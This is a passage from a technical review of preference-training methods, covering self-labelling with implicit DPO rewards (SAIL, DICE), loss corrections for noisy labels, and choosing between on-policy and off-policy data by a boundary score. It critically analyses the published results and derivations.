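Rewriting only the middle made little difference, but strictly on-policy samples lowered the IFEval score by almost 14 points, the opposite of what the controlled comparisons would suggest. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to volatility, since the policy and its training data change together. Wrong labels may also explain it. In the controlled comparisons, a reward or preference model labelled the fresh samples and could mark a good one as chosen. SPIN's rule rejects every fresh sample, even though the most recent version of the model is the most likely to have written a good one. The experiment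 did not measure how many labels were wrong, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

These methods also don't measure whether each generated answer deserves rejection. SPACE changes only the loss. T-SPIN and DITTO let one of the model's answers win against an older one, but only because it is newer. SAPO makes the rejected text more likely to deserve its label but doesn't check that it does. Wang and colleagues mention work by Yang and colleagues (2025) that comes closer by filtering the generated samples before each update.

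## Models that label their own samples, and corrections for wrong labels

Self-play fine-tuning takes every chosen output from a dataset, but a model can also generate both outputs in a pair. An outside judge would normally compare them, but several recent methods don't use one for most pairs. In these methods, developers first train the model on a limited set of outside preferences, then use its implicit reward, β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), to decide which of its own outputs to reject.

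### SAIL: eight images and a change in error

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, apply this idea to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL. They first train with Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for diffusion models, on 50,000 of the 851,293 usable pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2, a public collection of people's choices between generated images. In each later round, the model generates eight images for each of 10,000 or 20,000 further prompts and scores them itself.

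The exact probability of an image is hard to compute for a diffusion model, so the score uses prediction errors instead. SAIL adds random noise to a finished image, and both the current model and the original one predict that noise. The reward is approximately

r ≈ (β/2) · ( squared error of the original model − squared error of the current model )

averaged over ten random draws of the noise and its strength. Suppose the errors on image A are 0.1520 for the original model and 0.1512 for the current one, and on image B 0.1200 and 0.1198. With β = 5,000, A gets a reward of 2.0 and B gets 0.5, which puts A ahead with a probability of 82%. The current model's raw error is lower on B, but that may only mean that B has a large plain background that any model finds easy to predict.

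The highest-reward image becomes the chosen one and the lowest-reward image becomes the rejected one. He and colleagues then mix human-labelled pairs back in, at a stated human-to-generated ratio of 0.25, and run Diffusion-DPO again with the current model as the reference. They did this three times for SD1.5 and twice for SDXL. The table gives the results on 500 test prompts. Aesthetics rates an image without its prompt, and the other three columns come from models that predict human preferences.

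| | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 20.62 | −0.01 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 0.8 million pairs | 21.07 | 0.21 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| 50,000 human pairs only | 20.80 | 0.07 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, round 3 | 21.00 | 0.23 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| SDXL | 22.13 | 0.69 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 0.8 million pairs | 22.59 | 0.93 | 6.02 | 27.27 |
| 50,000 human pairs only | 22.40 | 0.87 | 6.04 | 27.08 |
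| SAIL, round 2 | 22.51 | 0.98 | 6.16 | 27.32 |

With both models, SAIL scored below full-data Diffusion-DPO on PickScore and above it, sometimes only slightly, on the other three measures. Diffusion-DPO's lead on PickScore is to be expected, since PickScore's developers fitted it to Pick-a-Pic choices and Diffusion-DPO had seen 17 times as many of them as SAIL. Still, the abstract's claim that SAIL consistently outperforms earlier methods is too strong. On SD1.5, SPO, which trains a separate reward model for the individual denoising steps, also beat SAIL on PickScore (21.20) and aesthetics (5.68).

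Self-labelling contributed much of the improvement. On SD1.5, the human pairs alone raised HPSv2 by 0.17, and the three self-labelled rounds added another 0.37. Two self-labelled rounds also improved the full Diffusion-DPO model, which had already been trained on all of Pick-a-Pic, raising its PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27 and its ImageReward from 0.21 to 0.43.

In the first round, He and colleagues raised HPSv2 from 26.38 to 26.49 by pairing the best and worst of the eight images, but only to 26.40 by pairing two at random. When they used an aesthetics scorer as the judge, aesthetics rose to 5.53, above SAIL's 5.46, but HPSv2 fell to 26.35, slightly below its value at the start of the round.

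The evidence for mixing in human pairs is weaker than the paper suggests. He and colleagues describe a significant drop in the second round without them, but only PickScore fell below its first-round value:

| | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| Round 2, with human pairs | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| Round 2, without human pairs | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |

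They report that without human pairs, images from different random starting points came to look alike while the model's confidence in its labels rose, to above 90% in some cases. They also say its labels became measurably less accurate, but give no figure.

### DICE: the same idea for chatbots

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, apply a similar method, DICE, to two chatbots already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward form a pair. Each round runs for 300 steps on 9,600 pairs.

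Without a length penalty, the implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. Chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts α per character from the reward, and searches for the α that makes chosen and rejected answers most similar in length. With α = 0.023, the average difference fell to 21 characters.

Nearly all of DICE's benefit depended on the length penalty. Before DICE, Zephyr-7B-beta had a length-controlled win rate of 12.69% on AlpacaEval 2. One round on purely self-labelled pairs raised it to 13.32% without the penalty and 18.88% with it. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate to 14.40% and cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876. Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried leaving the labels unchanged and penalising length in the DPO loss, as an earlier method does, which raised the win rate only to 16.30%.

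DICE also replays some of the original UltraFeedback pairs so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from them. The best share was half for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama-3-8B-DPO. In Zephyr's first round, replaying half made little difference with the length penalty in place (19.03% against 18.88%).

The next table compares the length-controlled win rates of DICE with those of further DPO on the old pairs and of a prompted judge, where the same model grades each answer from 0 to 5.

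| | Zephyr, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Llama, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on old pairs | 13.40 | 4.96 | – | 20.22 | 21.04 | – |
| Prompted judge | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| DICE | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |

Llama started at 18.20%, so two rounds of DICE had raised one model's score by about eight points and the other's by about nine. Chen, Liu and colleagues tuned β on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which may have inflated the scores of all the methods. But Llama's score also rose on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, from 22.32 to 39.13.

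The third round wiped out most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts every round was partly responsible. Another possible cause is the reference model. DICE measures the implicit reward against the model from the previous round, while SAIL always uses the original model. Let π_init be the model before any preference training, π₀ the model after DPO on outside labels, and π₁ the model after one self-labelled round. Then

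β log( π₁ / π_init ) = β log( π₁ / π₀ ) + β log( π₀ / π_init )

The last term contains what the model learned from the outside labels. From the second round on, DICE leaves it out and scores answers by the first term alone, so the outside labels influence the new labels only through the replayed pairs.

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this choice in a similar method. They started with a model that had a length-controlled win rate of 10.57% and compared ways of labelling the data for one more round of training. The win rate rose to 15.08% when rewards were measured against the initial model and to 13.73% when they were measured against the previous model. It reached 12.83% with the current model's likelihood and no reference model, and 13.57% with PairRM, an outside reward model trained on roughly 500,000 pairs. Kim and colleagues suggest that a fixed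 reward model gets worse at judging a policy's answers as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, whereas the implicit reward changes with the policy.

### How often the self-labels agree with another judge

Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the labels for 500 of DICE's first-round pairs with labels from GPT-4o. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's labels on 69.8% of them. A separate reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data matched on 62.4%, and a public reward model trained on 555,000 pairs matched on 65.6%. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

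This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that no policy ranked pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance. Their models were smaller, but the choice of pairs may matter more. A DICE pair is the best and worst of 16 answers according to the reward being tested. Suppose that reward has a correlation of only 0.2 with true quality, and that both are normally distributed. It would rank 56% of random pairs correctly, but about 69% of pairs that combine its best and worst of 16. A weakly correlated reward can therefore produce fairly good labels if only its highest- and lowest-scoring answers are paired. This selection also gives the implicit reward an advantage over the two other models, which weren't used to pick the pairs.

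If GPT-4o is right, about 30% of the labels are wrong. Random errors at that rate cost ordinary DPO most of its training signal.

### A loss for a known error rate

The robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues removes this effect when errors are random and their rate e is known and below 0.5. Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss at margin m. A wrong label swaps the two answers and turns m into −m. The corrected loss ℓ should equal, on average over such flips, the loss that the true label would have given. This has to hold whichever answer is better:

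(1 − e) · ℓ(m) + e · ℓ(−m) = L(m)

(1 − e) · ℓ(−m) + e · ℓ(m) = L(−m)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, eliminates ℓ(−m) and leaves

ℓ(m) = [ (1 − e) · L(m) − e · L(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

If 30% of labels are wrong (e = 0.3) and the policy favors the better answer by a margin of 1, the DPO loss is 0.313 with the right label and 1.313 with the wrong one. The corrected loss is −0.437 with the right label and 2.063 with the wrong one. Its expected value is 0.7 × (−0.437) + 0.3 × 2.063 = 0.313, the same as the DPO loss with the right label.

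A common alternative is label softening, also called label smoothing or conservative DPO. It treats each label as uncertain by using the loss (1 − e) · L(m) + e · L(−m). The table below compares the gradient weights when 30% of labels are wrong and the policy puts the better answer ahead by 0.5.

| | Weight, right label | Weight, wrong label | Net pull | Margin where pull stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
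| DPO, all labels right | 0.38 | – | 0.38 | none |
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Softened | 0.08 | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Corrected | 1.13 | 1.37 | 0.38 | none |

Softening every label makes the problem worse here because it has the same effect as flipping 30% of the labels a second time, which leaves 42% of them wrong. The corrected loss instead adds e / (1 − 2e), or 0.75, to every pair's weight. This makes mislabeled pairs push the model harder in the wrong direction, but correctly labeled pairs are more numerous, so their total weight increases more.

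In two experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, the corrected loss did best, followed by DPO and then softening. In the film-review test with 40% of labels flipped, the mean reward after 1,000 steps was 0.99 with the corrected loss, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with softening. They also trained Llama-2-7B on real preference data from Anthropic. The label error rate in that data is unknown, so they assumed 10%, which had worked best in tests with a smaller model. The win rate improved over the SFT model's by 51% with the corrected loss, 46% with DPO and 39% with softening.

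The correction makes the loss noisier. In the example with a margin of 1, the loss on a single pair has a mean of 0.313 and a standard deviation of 1.15. Because the weight never falls below 0.75, a network that can memorise individual pairs is continually pushed hard to memorise the mislabelled ones.

### Softening only the doubtful pairs

Kim and colleagues soften only the labels that look doubtful. They start with an SFT version of Mistral-7B and train it on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 3.3% of the dataset. They then run three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and the one with the lower implicit reward is labeled as rejected.

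The policy's current confidence in a pair's label is σ(m), where m is the pair's margin. Kim and colleagues take the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence, judged against a running average over recent samples, and give the opposite label a weight of 0.1 in the loss. Every pair starts a round with a confidence of exactly 50%, which probably explains why they start softening labels this way only after a fifth of the steps.

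A policy that learns from its own labels may be a poor detector of mistakes in them. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate what a more strongly trained model would say. For each token, they combine the scores (logits) of the two models that DPO already uses:

(1 + λ) · score under the current model − λ · score under the reference model

where λ is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. This exaggerates whatever training has changed so far. If the resulting probabilities needed no rescaling to sum to one, it would simply multiply every margin by 1 + λ, and the same pairs would end up in the bottom 10%. The rescaling does change the order somewhat, but the detector still uses only versions of the model that supplied the labels.

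| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.58 | 4.72 | 6.34 |
| DPO on 2,000 pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
| Self-labels, no softening | 14.41 | 19.91 | 6.86 |
| With softening | 14.70 | 19.94 | 7.09 |
| With softening and extrapolation | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |

Most of the gain came from the self-labelled data. Kim and colleagues' best length-controlled win rate in this table is also higher than the 11.75% of a model trained on all of UltraFeedback. Softening and extrapolation together added one point, and extrapolation lowered the MT-Bench score. When Kim and colleagues repeated two rounds of training with three different draws of 2,000 pairs, the length-controlled win rate ranged from 13.77% to 16.38%, so one point may well be chance. Softening probably has little effect, because at a margin of 0 it lowers the weight of one pair in ten from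 0.5 to 0.4, which reduces the total weight by 2%.

Length was a problem here too, as the average answer grew from 901 characters in the SFT model to 2,749 after two rounds. Between rounds 2 and 3, the raw win rate rose from 19.94% to 21.13%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 16.23% to 15.39%. The gains over DPO on the 2,000 pairs were much smaller for stronger starting models, for example from 24.17% to 25.03% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

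### Keep, soften, drop or flip

How best to treat a doubtful pair depends on q, the probability that its label is wrong. At a margin of 0, a pair's average useful contribution is its gradient weight times (1 − 2q), where a correctly labelled pair with a weight of 1 contributes 1.

| Treatment | Weight | q = 10% | q = 45% | q = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Soften by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
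| Drop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Corrected loss, e = 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.50 |

Pairs with q near 50% contribute little to training on average, so dropping them loses little and removes noise. SAIL and DICE already do this on a large scale by training on only two of eight images or two of 16 answers. If q were known for every pair, a good rule would be to weight each pair in proportion to 1 − 2q. Softening each label by exactly its q gives this weighting at a margin of 0. Softening every label by the same amount, as in Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison, doesn't distinguish good pairs from bad ones.

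Flipping a label helps only if q, the probability that the label is wrong, is above 50%. When a model labels its own samples, the reward it used for labelling can never justify a flip, because the model chose the answer that the reward rated more likely to be better. Flipping therefore requires another source of information. Chowdhury and colleagues mention two heuristics from earlier work on reward models, flipping suspicious labels and adding an adaptive margin to the loss, but do not compare them with their own loss.

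### Errors that the model shares with its labels

All these treatments need an estimate of q, and a self-labelled dataset can't provide a trustworthy one. Suppose the model writes two answers about the wine stain. One says to blot and rinse in cold water, and the other adds four steps, including a hot wash that sets the stain. If the implicit reward is higher for answers with extra steps, the longer answer becomes the chosen one. Training on many such pairs strengthens the preference for extra steps, and in the next round the model labels similar pairs the same way with a larger margin.

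Low confidence identifies labels that don't fit the rest of the data, so it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. The model learns those quickly and becomes more confident in them. The corrected loss doesn't help either, because it assumes that errors are random. If 30% of labels are wrong because the model is always wrong about one kind of answer, the correction raises the initial weight of those pairs from 0.5 to 1.25, and there are no correctly labelled pairs of the same kind to offset them.

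DICE's preference for length is a shared error of this kind. Chen, Liu and colleagues could remove it because they knew to look for it and length is easy to measure. Factual and logical mistakes are much harder to penalise with a formula. Kim and colleagues' model improved in most MT-Bench categories, but it barely improved in coding and got worse at mathematics. They note that other preference-training methods often have this problem too, so self-labelling may not be the cause. *Improving Text to Image Generation with Intrinsic Self Confidence Rewards* (2026) uses an image model's own confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a confident mistake could also earn a high reward there.

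Agreement with another model doesn't show how many self-labels are right, because the two models may share errors. Suppose GPT-4o mislabels 20% of DICE's pairs. If its errors are independent of the implicit reward's, 69.8% agreement means that 83% of the self-labels are right. If the implicit reward makes all of GPT-4o's mistakes as well as its own, only 49.8% are right, which is no better than random labeling. Some overlap is likely, because GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers that both chatbots learned from. The judge in AlpacaEval 2 is also a GPT-4 model, so the same mistakes may raise the reported win rates.

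Labels from outside this loop can break it if they cover the kinds of answers the model mislabels. Human-labeled pairs reused from an old dataset may include few such answers, especially after several rounds of training. People could instead label a sample of the model's newest pairs. A sample of 500 would give developers the overall error rate to within about four percentage points. But for a type of answer that appears in only a tenth of the pairs, the margin of error would be up to 14 points, so they would need a larger sample or one that deliberately includes more pairs of that type.

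## Choosing the data source by the model's stage of training

In the controlled comparisons, fresh samples from the model usually worked better than older answers or answers from other sources. Sun and colleagues found exceptions among some models, and they argue that the right source depends on how far a model's preference training has progressed. The title of another version of their paper, *Diversity First, Quality Later*, summarizes their explanation.

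In these experiments, both answers in a pair come from the same source, and a preference model picks the better one. Choosing off-policy data therefore leaves the model's own answers out of training rather than marking them as rejected.

### Two rounds and two sources

Sun and colleagues trained three models for two rounds of DPO. Off-policy rounds used answer pairs from UltraFeedback. In on-policy rounds, the model wrote two new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM labelled the pairs from both sources. Each round was a single pass over the data with β = 0.01.

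The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Zephyr-7B, the SFT model that SPIN also started from. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for every combination of sources.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| On-policy | – | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
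| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama improved more from training on its own answers than on UltraFeedback in every round. In round 1 it gained three times as much from its own answers, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from UltraFeedback. But after an off-policy round, Zephyr's own answers became the better source by a wide margin. Training Zephyr for one round on each source brought it to 33.28% in one order and 22.22% in the other. This difference is the study's best evidence that the better data source for a model changes during training.

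Phi-2 improved little with either data source and got worse in two of its three on-policy rounds. Sun and colleagues give no error bars. With 805 prompts, a 6% win rate has a standard error of up to about 0.8 percentage points, so most of Phi-2's changes could be noise.

Repeated data may explain part of the pattern. UltraFeedback is a fixed dataset, so a second off-policy round probably reuses the same pairs. Zephyr gained 12.65 points from its first off-policy round and 3.00 from a second one immediately after it. When an on-policy round came first, the off-policy pairs were still new, and training on them added 8.52 points. Repetition can't explain why on-policy training added 5.58 points at the start but 12.51 after off-policy training, because Zephyr's own answers were new in both cases.

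### Diverse answers first, good answers later

Sun and colleagues divide preference training into two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and rarely generates answers the labeller would rate highly. Sampling more of its answers is a poor way to find good ones, so training needs a varied set of answers that shows what the labeller prefers. In the preference fine-tuning stage, the model has roughly learned these preferences and benefits more from high-quality answers, which it can now generate itself. By this account, Llama was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after an off-policy round, and Phi-2 never reached it.

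To test the account, they needed a dataset that was off-policy for Zephyr but otherwise resembled on-policy data. They generated two answers to each prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labeled them with PairRM, and trained Zephyr on the labeled pairs.

| Source of the pairs | Zephyr's gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2, after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.41 | 8.55 |
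| Zephyr itself | 5.58 | 12.51 |

Llama's answers were better than UltraFeedback's. On 805 training prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama answer to the chosen UltraFeedback answer 58.84% of the time after correcting for length. The Llama pairs were less diverse. Sun and colleagues measured diversity by the difference between the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers under the model in training, which stayed near zero for the Llama pairs and varied widely for the UltraFeedback pairs.

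Since quality and diversity changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Separating them would take four datasets, with high and low diversity at each level of quality. The diversity measure is also crude because it compares answers only by log-likelihood. If the answer with salt and the one with peroxide both had a log-likelihood of −100, they would count as identical, but two wordings of the same advice would count as very different if theirs were −60 and −120.

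The experiment shows that good answers alone were not enough. In round 1, Llama's answers helped Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own did, although Llama was by far the better chatbot. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, which fits poorly with this result.

Answer length suggests a reason. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters before training, 1,903 after a round of training on UltraFeedback, and only 1,223 after a round on Llama's answers, although Llama's answers were about 1,900 characters long. Two long, detailed Llama answers differ little from each other in these respects, so DPO rewards neither length nor detail. UltraFeedback contains answers from many models, and its pairs probably differ more in both. If so, "diversity" here mostly means contrast between the two answers, and a developer could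 also get it by pairing answers from two different models.

### The boundary measurement algorithm

Sun and colleagues propose a test that developers can run before training a model to determine which stage it is in. The test uses the preference model, the two dataset answers to each prompt and two answers from the current model.

1. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of the model's answers with each of the dataset's answers, which makes four comparisons.
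2. Each win for the model's answer adds one to a count V_on, and each win for the dataset's answer adds one to V_off.
3. After all prompts, the larger count decides. If V_on is larger, the model is in the fine-tuning stage and should train on its own answers. If V_off is larger, it is in the injection stage and should train on the dataset.

The boundary score is V_on / (V_on + V_off), with a threshold of 0.5. (The paper's results table defines it with V_off on top, but the published scores fit the algorithm only if they are the model's share of wins.)

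Suppose there are three prompts:

| Prompt | Wins for the model's answers | Wins for the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a wine stain | 3 | 1 |
| Write a retirement poem | 1 | 3 |
| Work out a train's arrival time | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The score is 5/12, or 0.42, so the developer trains on the dataset. The algorithm chooses one source for the whole round, so the training data includes the dataset's answers about the wine stain, although the model's own were better. Sun and colleagues leave smoother ways of blending the two sources to future work.

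Their derivation starts from an ideal distribution π_G, defined by

P(A preferred to B) = σ( log π_G(A) − log π_G(B) )

An answer whose reward is one unit higher is thus 2.7 times as likely under π_G. They argue that preference data should resemble samples from π_G, because a finite dataset works best when it represents all possible comparisons well. They must then decide whether the model or the dataset's source is closer to π_G. Nobody can calculate that distance directly, so they count how often each source's likelihoods rank two answers in the same order as the preference model does.

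This reduces to counting wins under one more assumption, that each source assigns a higher likelihood to its own answers than to the other source's. The model then agrees with the preference model exactly when its own answer wins. On 2,000 prompts, the models in the main experiments assigned a higher likelihood to their own answers in 84% to 97% of comparisons. The assumption could not be checked for the dataset, because no single model wrote UltraFeedback.

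The derivation has a gap because Sun and colleagues treat two distributions as the same if they rank answers in the same order. A policy that splits its probability 99% to 1% between two answers can rank them in the same order as one that splits it 60% to 40%, even though the distributions differ. The algorithm is easier to defend as a plain comparison of quality, but it doesn't measure diversity, which a model in the injection stage is supposed to need.

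Self-play fine-tuning always chooses the dataset's answer and rejects the model's, without using a judge, so the boundary score also estimates how often that label would be wrong by PairRM's ranking. Before training, the score was 0.23 for Phi-2, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.62 for Llama. At those error rates, the share of the training signal left at the first step would be 54% for Phi-2, 20% for Zephyr and −24% for Llama. Automatically rejecting Llama's answers would therefore train it in the wrong direction, at least by PairRM's ranking. The figures would be better if the developer used only the better dataset answer for each prompt. Zephyr's score shows that a dataset can be the better source even when the model's own answers win 40% of comparisons.

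### How often the score was right

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, each after one pass of SFT on UltraChat. The next table gives the boundary score before each round of DPO and on-policy data's lead over off-policy data after that round, in points of length-controlled win rate. If the algorithm works, the lead should be positive when the score is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

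| | Score at start | Lead | Score after off-policy round | Lead | Score after on-policy round | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.62 | +6.3 | 0.66 | +12.7 | 0.69 | +8.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40 | −7.1 | 0.66 | +9.5 | 0.58 | −3.1 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | −1.8 | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | −2.4 | 0.47 | −1.6 | 0.38 | −1.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | −0.3 | 0.26 | −0.5 | 0.24 | −0.6 |

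The score correctly predicted the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception is Zephyr after an on-policy round, where the score of 0.58 pointed to the model's own answers but UltraFeedback did better by three points. The differences for Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia are small, and none is more than about two standard errors from zero, but all nine are negative, which is harder to attribute to chance.

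The idea of an injection stage explains little about Pythia's results. Pythia's win rate was 1.81% before training, fell in round 1 with either data source, and ended at 2.79% in the best two-round run. If a model needs diverse data, one would expect that data to help it more than this. Qwen fits the idea better, since two off-policy rounds raised its win rate from 5.41% to 9.27%.

Sun and colleagues also replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, an older method without a reference model. Its loss is max(0, δ − log( π(chosen) / π(rejected) )) plus an SFT term. The negative gradient disappears once the chosen answer is more likely than the rejected one by the margin δ. Across Llama, Zephyr and Phi-2, the score identified the better data source in eight of nine cases, one of them a near-tie. In the case it got wrong, an off-policy round had brought Llama to a win rate of 28.88%. The score of 0.66 then indicated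 that Llama should train on its own answers, but doing so cut the win rate to 12.66%. Sun and colleagues call this a model collapse and suspect that the difference between the loss functions caused it, because DPO raised the win rate at the same point.

Over both methods, the score chose correctly in 22 of 24 cases. Always choosing off-policy data would have been right in 16.

### Stage, size or ability

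Developers can calculate the score before training, without knowing which data will work better. This takes little work, because a sample of 1,000 prompts would estimate the score to within about three percentage points. But the score measures the model relative to one dataset, so "stage" is a misleading term. If a developer replaced UltraFeedback with much weaker answers, Phi-2 could move into the fine-tuning stage without any training.

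Model size predicts the better data source less well than the score does. Pythia and Zephyr have nearly the same number of parameters but behaved differently, and the better source for Zephyr changed even though its size stayed the same.

Earlier preference training is a better explanation, since Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences, while the other four models had only gone through SFT. A developer could therefore use off-policy data first and then the model's own answers. This rule works for Llama and for Zephyr's best run but fails for Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, which still did better with UltraFeedback in round 2.

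General ability predicts the results about as well as the boundary score does. Using on-policy data when the model's current length-controlled win rate is above 15%, and off-policy data otherwise, is the right choice in 23 of the 24 cases. That cutoff was chosen with the results already known, whereas Sun and colleagues' threshold follows from their argument. Still, the experiments can't distinguish a change of stage from a simpler rule that a model should learn from its own answers once they are good enough.

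Coverage is another possible explanation. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* notes that answers from a different model have their own coverage constant. Zephyr's early answers may have covered the target policy poorly, while UltraFeedback's may have covered it well. An off-policy round would then bring Zephyr close enough to that policy for its own samples to be informative. For a weak model like Phi-2, a large enough batch of on-policy pairs should eventually work if coverage is the problem, but the two-stage account implies that the developer should change the data source instead.

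The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) gives some support to the order that suited Zephyr. It recommends off-policy data for introducing behaviour a model lacks and finds that the results are often more robust if on-policy correction follows. This is a judgement about training in general, based on a broad literature, and the survey does not test the boundary between stages.

*CroCo* (2026) suggests the opposite. The method trains multilingual models on preference pairs they generate themselves. For EuroLLM-9B, pairs generated by another model, aya-3B, brought gains of at most 1.7 points and often none, while its own pairs won in 10 of 14 settings. The paper concludes that the source of the data matters, rather than its quality. However, aya-3B is a third of EuroLLM's size and may write worse answers. Its pairs also come from a single model, so they are more like the Llama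 pairs that did little for Zephyr in round 1 than like UltraFeedback. *CroCo* is therefore evidence against off-policy data of that kind, but it doesn't show that a varied dataset would have failed.

### One labeller and one benchmark

In Sun and colleagues' main experiments, PairRM labels the training pairs, stands in for true human preferences in the theory, and determines the boundary score. A model is therefore in the fine-tuning stage if PairRM ranks its answers above UltraFeedback's. With a different labeller, the same model could be on the other side of the boundary.

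The labeller's accuracy may also depend on the source of the answers. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters labelled the pairs, and offline training consistently beat online training. The paper attributes this to the offline answers being similar to those the labeller had learned from. Something similar could have happened to Phi-2. If PairRM is poor at ranking two weak answers by the same model, many of Phi-2's on-policy labels would be close to random. A better labeller might then make the same samples useful.

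The size of the effects depends on the set-up. With SLiC-HF, Llama gained only one and a half times as much from its own answers in round 1 as from UltraFeedback, instead of three times as much. Neither the threefold advantage nor a cutoff of 15% is likely to carry over to another laboratory. AlpacaEval 2 was also the only measure of success, and it consists mostly of general chat instructions, so the results are weak evidence about tasks with a single correct answer, such as mathematics.

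One of the test prompts asks for a suitable word to complete the sentence "She was wearing a ____ dress." Before preference training, Zephyr answered "Red". After the off-policy and on-policy rounds that produced its highest win rate, it listed ten kinds of dress, most with a description, and offered to help further. Sun and colleagues chose this example for its short prompt, so it may not be typical. But the model's average answer also grew, from 824 to 2,575 characters. We can't tell, even from a length-controlled win rate, whether a person who asked for one word would have preferred the list.

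## Mixing the two sources, and how much the rejected answer matters

Sun and colleagues changed the data source between rounds, but both answers in a pair always came from the same source. Developers can also combine sources within a round. The best way to do this depends on what each answer in a pair contributes to training, which two papers from 2025 disagree about. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that of the rejected ones matters little. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues find that a model can improve by training on pairs in which both answers are worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other.

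### When DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues analyse a set-up close to self-play fine-tuning. The chosen answers come from a fixed source, such as human writers or a stronger model. Each rejected answer is a fresh sample from the current policy, and no judge compares the two. Pan and colleagues prove that, in this set-up, DPO does almost the same thing as SFT on the chosen answers.

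The proof starts from the gradient step for one pair, whose weight is σ( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ). When β is small, the implicit rewards are small too, and the weight is close to 1/2 for every pair. The average step is then roughly

(β/2) · [ average of ∇log π(chosen) − average of ∇log π(rejected) ]

The first average is an SFT step. The second is zero, because the rejected answers come from π itself and probabilities always sum to one:

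Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

Suppose the model gives the peroxide answer 70% of the time, and each answer has its own score. When training rejects the peroxide answer, its score falls by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. In the other 30% of cases, training rejects a different answer, and the peroxide answer's score rises by an amount proportional to 0.7. The two effects cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7.

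A closer approximation of the weight, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, adds a pull towards the reference model. This step also requires that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt be independent of each other. Training then approximately minimises

SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π‖π_ref)

So if a developer rejects the model's fresh answers without reading them, the rejections themselves neither help nor hurt much. The model still learns to imitate the chosen answers, so it gets worse if those are worse than its own.

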